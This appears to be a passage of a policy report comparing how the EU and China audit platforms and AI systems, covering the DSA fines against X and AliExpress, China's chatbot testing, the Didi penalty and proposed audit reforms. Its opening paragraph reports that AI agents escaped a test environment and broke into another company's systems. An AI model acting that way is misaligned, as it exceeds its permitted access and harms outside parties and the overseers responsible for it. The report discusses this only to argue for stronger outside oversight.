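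Outsiders also need enough access to investigate. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They could establish facts about the documents and systems they saw, but they could not query the main model involved to test whether it would do the same again. California's law on leading AI models didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, because it covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

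## Turning findings into corrections: the two systems compared

Outsiders can follow one audit finding about X through most stages of the EU system because the European Commission's decision against the company is public. In 2024 FTI, X's first auditor, tried to query X's public database of adverts through its programming interface (API) and got an error message. X now has until mid-January 2027 to provide a working API.

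### A failed test at X

Article 39 of the DSA requires very large services to keep a searchable database of their adverts and offer API access to it. FTI recorded an error but still concluded that X complied.

By then the Commission had already opened proceedings against X, in December 2023, and had sent it preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, six weeks before the end of the period that FTI audited. The audit therefore can't have prompted the case, but X later cited FTI's positive conclusion in its defence.

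The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) replies that the Commission does not have to accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". It then counts FTI's failed test against X, as a finding that "alone points to a lack of compliance". X claimed to have fixed the bug in July 2024, but the API still didn't work when the Commission tried it in February 2025. The decision also quotes FTI's remark that the average user would find the search results too hard to handle.

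Most of the proof came from elsewhere. The Commission's staff found that the search tool made users wait 200 seconds for a report. When they bypassed this delay, which the Commission considers intentional, they got the same reports in 15 seconds without errors. The researcher Paul Bouchaud compared the database with adverts that 151 users in France had seen. Of 250 adverts drawn at random, 58 per cent were in the search results. The margin of error is about six percentage points, or somewhat more because some adverts shared an advertiser. Probably at least a third of the adverts were missing.

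X also argued that its audit showed the law was open to different interpretations, so it had not been negligent. The Commission rejected this too and fined X 120 million euros over the database, researchers' access to public data and the misleading "verified" badges. A positive audit opinion therefore did not protect X from a finding of breach or a fine.

FTI's test result was more useful to the Commission than its conclusion, which gives auditors a good reason to publish their test results even when they withhold an opinion. BDO, which replaced FTI, gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, and the Commission treated missing conclusions like these as a further reason not to rely on an audit.

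### From the fine to the correction

After the fine, X had 90 working days to submit an action plan, which had to include another independent audit and specify the auditor, method and timing. The European Board for Digital Services judged the plan's audit measures insufficient in June 2026. The Commission still accepted the plan on 16 July after clarifying several points, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) explains.

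X has six months to make the changes and must then submit the audit. Any recommendations from this audit are compulsory, unlike those from a yearly audit. If X meets the deadline, the correction will have taken just over three years from the opening of the case. The courts may still overturn the fine, which two groups of X's companies and Elon Musk have each challenged, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

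A company can settle parts of an investigation earlier by offering binding commitments. Meta, for example, promised to make it easier to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). In June 2025 AliExpress made commitments on advertising, recommender systems and several other matters. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the Commission found these commitments lacked measurable targets and external verification.

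Those commitments did not cover how AliExpress assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products. On 20 July 2026, the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching its duties to assess and reduce that risk, the largest DSA fine so far (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Albert notes that AliExpress's auditor had given no conclusion on those duties in the first round of audits because of the investigation.

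*La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* reproduces the full announcement, which says that AliExpress overestimated how well it detected illegal products and did not realistically compare the number of moderators with their workload. Tests by the Commission's staff also showed that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. AliExpress told DW that it planned to appeal. It had until 20 October to submit an action plan, so if everyone used the full time allowed, the Commission would decide on the plan around 20 December 2026.

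The table compares the evidence the European Commission has named in four cases. The Temu row draws on a Commission press release, and the Meta row draws on the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

| Case | Evidence the Commission names | Part played by the yearly audit |
|---|---|---|
| X, advert database (fined December 2025) | Its own trials, outside studies, the audit | Supporting evidence against X |
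| Temu, illegal products (fined 200 million euros in May 2026) | Risk assessments, replies to its questions, information from third parties, customs data, test purchases | None mentioned |
| AliExpress, illegal products (fined July 2026) | Risk assessments, replies to its questions, information from third parties, its own investigations | None mentioned |
| Meta, scam adverts (preliminary findings, 3 December 2026) | Public evidence, Meta's replies, complaints passed on by three national regulators | None mentioned |

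The lists for Temu and AliExpress are not exhaustive, so the audits may have contributed something. But in these cases the Commission clearly relied more on its own tests, the companies' documents and outside complaints, partly because auditors often stop giving conclusions on a duty once the Commission investigates it. The comparison is also a little unfair to the auditors, because a platform that corrects a fault early because of an audit may never face a case.

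### What happens to a finding in China

A poor test result usually delays a new chatbot's filing. If a service is already in use, the authorities can set a deadline for corrections, issue a warning or fine, suspend updates or order app stores to remove the app.

The Chinese procedure can be much faster than the EU's. The CAC announced 63 improvements by the delivery and ride-hailing platforms about three months after calling the companies in, though outsiders can't verify the improvements. The EU's AliExpress case took 28 months from its opening to the fine.

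The best-known severe penalty is the one against the ride-hailing company Didi. In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of Didi, stopped it from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars, and two of its executives 1 million yuan each. It listed 16 violations, including analysing almost 54 billion records of passengers' travel intentions without clearly telling them. The CAC also said that Didi had endangered national security, but withheld the details. Didi accepted the decision, and its app returned to the stores in January 2023.

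The case concerned how Didi handled data, not whether its software treated drivers or passengers fairly. It is still relevant to algorithm audits because the fine was about 80,000 times the maximum under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. An inspector can therefore threaten a provider with a far larger fine by showing that its algorithm misuses personal information than by showing only that it neglected its algorithm review.

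Didi also lost access to new customers a year before the CAC published its findings. X and AliExpress, by contrast, kept operating while they read and answered the Commission's preliminary findings. This approach protects a company from a mistaken accusation but leaves users exposed for longer if the accusation is right.

### The two systems side by side

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
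| Who chooses and pays the auditor or assessor? | The platform chooses and pays its DSA auditor. Providers also pay the notified bodies that assess some high-risk AI | The authorities test chatbots without charging a fee. Companies pay for data audits and choose the firm, within the CAC's requirements |
| When does the check happen? | Every year for very large services; before sale for high-risk AI, starting in December 2027 | Before launch for public chatbots; through reviews, audits and campaigns for services in use |
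| Who sets the criteria? | Often the platform itself under the DSA; standards bodies under the AI Act | The authorities and a national standard for chatbots; often the company itself for algorithm reviews |
| What does the examiner test? | Internal controls and documents; the system's behaviour if the auditor has doubts | The content of a chatbot's answers; the lawfulness of data handling |
| What becomes public? | Edited audit reports, risk assessments and companies' responses | Short registry entries, lists of filed services and selected results of campaigns |
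| Who can contest the result? | The company, in the EU courts. Users can complain to a regulator about the service | The company can challenge a formal penalty, but a filing that is merely delayed gives it nothing to appeal against |
| What is the sanction? | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA | Up to 100,000 yuan under the 2022 rules; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under data law; suspension or removal |

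### Dependence on clients and on politics

A private auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. X replaced FTI after the firm reached negative conclusions on risk management, and other auditors will have noticed. Professional discipline only partly limits this leniency. Albert points out that the British regulator fined BDO 6.5 million pounds in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a matter unrelated to X. Still, FTI's audits of Pornhub show that a paid auditor can be strict.

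The CAC doesn't depend on the companies for business, but it follows the Communist Party's priorities. The Chinese standard for chatbots calls for at least 400 test questions on violations of "socialist core values" but sets no pass mark for accuracy. Political attention can also help people, as it helped delivery riders when the Party's leaders took up the protection of gig workers. But no independent auditor would continue the checks if that attention moved elsewhere.

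Politics affects the Commission too. Albert describes its enforcement on systemic risks as slow and cautious, partly because it expects retaliation from some American technology companies and the Trump administration. The two largest DSA fines so far went to Chinese marketplaces. It is much easier to prove that a toy is dangerous than that a platform has damaged civic debate, though some may also suspect favouritism towards American companies. Companies can ask the EU courts to review a fine, but they have less protection in China because the Party leads both the courts and the CAC.

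In the EU, an auditor paid by its client may be lenient about failings in any area, whereas a Chinese regulator that answers to political leaders may be strict about the subjects they care about and ignore the rest. Anyone relying on a positive result should therefore ask who paid the auditor if the result is from the EU, and which subjects the authorities tested if it is from China.

### Vague duties and exact tests

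The DSA required AliExpress to assess its risks diligently but did not specify how to measure them. AliExpress used a single quantitative indicator, which the Commission found did not adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products off the site.

Such a figure can mislead. Suppose a marketplace flags 1,000 illegal listings and removes 950 of them, a removal rate of 95 per cent. If its filters missed another 4,000 illegal listings, it has removed only 950 of 5,000, or 19 per cent. To estimate how many it missed, an auditor has to draw a random sample from all listings, including those the filters passed.

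Vague duties let a regulator reject a bad measure that nobody anticipated, but companies may learn what the law requires only when they are fined. The Chinese standard for chatbots gives companies a target in advance, and two that both reach 90 per cent have at least taken similar tests. But a company that reaches the target has little reason to look for harms outside the 31 listed risks. Exact tests suit harms that an assessor can recognise in a single answer, while a broad duty is better for harms that arise from how a whole service works.

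### Public reports and confidential files

Public audit reports let outsiders find mistakes that the auditor and the regulator missed. Researchers could compare EY's tests of YouTube and Facebook only because both reports were public. Outsiders cannot compare two Chinese chatbots this way, because the authorities publish neither their test questions nor the models' results.

The EU is less open about enforcement than about audits. A committee of the US House of Representatives was the first to publish the Commission's decision on X, in January 2026. The Commission released it only months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, writes that the Commission generally presumes that the evidence it collects should stay secret.

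An audit can become a reason for secrecy. When a journalist asked for X's 2023 risk assessment, the Commission refused to consider releasing it, partly because disclosure might undermine an independent audit. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* reports that the European Ombudswoman criticised how the Commission handled the request.

Keeping test questions and interview notes secret is useful. A company can't train its model on test questions it has never seen, and engineers may speak more openly about faults if competitors won't read their answers. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of tests, the failure rate or the version of the model.

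### What comparative scholars expected

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, Wang (2024) argues that China should add algorithm audits to its transparency rules. Disclosure helps little if the people affected can't understand the technical details, and lawsuits often fail for lack of proof. Wang cites research on employment discrimination cases in which 34 per cent of plaintiffs lost because they couldn't show that their identity had caused the unfair treatment. An algorithm would make that link even harder to prove.

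Under Wang's proposal, auditors recognised by the regulators would examine high-risk systems using the training and test data. They would issue a certificate and check any important change before the company introduced it. Limited-risk systems would only need to be registered. Companies could show their source code to the auditor instead of making it public.

China has since adopted part of this by introducing personal information compliance audits in 2025, but these cover only data handling. The final rules are also weaker than the draft Wang discussed.

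Wang took the DSA as a model before its first audit reports came out. Those reports weaken the case for copying it, because auditors declined to give assurance on algorithms in general and did not assess duties that were under investigation. Wang's version would be stronger in two respects, since regulators would recognise the auditors and important changes would need an advance check, but companies would still hire their own auditors. People harmed by an algorithm in China still have no independent report to take to court, which is the problem Wang identified.

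Wang also thought the fines under the 2022 rules were too low to deter large companies. Consistent with this, the CAC later complained that some platforms refused to correct problems until their competitors did. Didi's fine shows that other Chinese laws can be a much greater deterrent, but only for conduct they cover.

In *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) contrasted the EU's "horizontal" approach, in which one law covers nearly all uses of AI, with China's "vertical" approach, in which each kind of algorithm has its own regulation. They expected each side to need elements of the other's approach. The EU would leave precise requirements to standards bodies, while China could use its algorithm registry across many regulations.

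They were largely right about the registry, which the 2023 measures on generative AI used again. But it did not remain the uniform tool they described, because the authorities added the stricter filing for chatbots.

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan worried that industry might dominate the standards bodies in the EU and set weak requirements. The first problem, however, was that the standards were late, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Their concern may still prove justified, but nobody can judge that until the standards are complete.

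They also warned that some Chinese requirements were so vague that regulators could force almost any change on a company. The duty to review recommendation algorithms is still that vague. The rules on the content of chatbots' answers are less so because they now give companies exact figures, though officials can still demand changes beyond them. The contrast between horizontal and vertical rules therefore explains how each side organised its laws better than it predicts how strict an audit will be. Knowing who sets the criteria and who can reject the result is more useful for predicting strictness.

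### Reforms and what they would cost

If the European Commission assigned the auditors, a platform could no longer replace a strict one. Some evidence that this would help comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned auditors who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a second team might repeat their measurements. The assigned auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories reduced their pollution. But the experiment changed the choice of auditor, the pay and the checks together, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would help. Pollution is also far easier to measure than the quality of a risk assessment.

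Platforms would have to pay into a common fund. The existing supervisory fee would not be enough, because it can't exceed 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income. A platform that made a profit of 2 billion euros would pay at most 1 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. The Commission would also share the blame for a bad audit, which might make it reluctant to contradict one. In China, assignment by the CAC would end auditors' dependence on their clients but tie them more closely to the CAC's priorities.

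An easier first step would be to let the Commission reject a platform's choice of auditor. It already has a similar power after a fine, when the company has to name the auditor in its action plan. X's case shows the limits of this power, since the Commission accepted the plan although the Board considered the audit measures insufficient.

**Compulsory rotation.** The DSA lets a firm audit the same provider for ten years, which is long enough for an auditor to become attached to its client. A shorter limit would bring in new auditors sooner, but each would have to learn the provider's systems from the beginning. Providers would also have few firms to choose from, because three do most of the audits. If a provider had to replace one of the three and had recently bought related services from another, only one would be left.

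Rotation also doesn't stop a platform from choosing a more lenient successor, as Albert suspects X did. A fixed term would address this better. If an auditor had a four-year contract that the platform could end early only with the Commission's consent, a negative opinion in the first year would not endanger the remaining three. But the platform would also be stuck with an incompetent auditor unless the Commission agreed to end the contract.

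The Commission used an independent testing organisation for the test purchases in the Temu case, and Commission staff tested X's database themselves. A permanent public body could run such tests every year, including on the duties that private auditors skip during investigations. It would need engineers, who can earn far more at technology companies, and a steady supply of new test accounts and questions. It might also follow political priorities, as China's tests do. To reduce that risk, the law could require it to test every duty in turn and publish its methods and results.

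Testing bodies would also be useful after a fine. In the action plan that the Commission accepted in October 2026, Temu promises "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures reduce illegal products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Repeating the test purchases would be a good check on those metrics, because Temu wouldn't know which orders were tests.

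Common test standards would make audits comparable and prevent each platform from choosing a definition it already meets. Pinterest and Snapchat, for example, could no longer both pass an audit of the same duty under very different definitions of "easily accessible". But as with the AI Act and the Chinese standard, standards take years to write, the companies they bind help to write them, and developers can train a model to pass a known test.

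Auditors could agree much sooner on how to report a test, because that does not require anyone to agree on how much harm is too much. They could, for instance, always state the largest failure rate compatible with the result. An auditor who checked 25 cases and found no failures would then have to print "up to 11 per cent" beside the positive conclusion.
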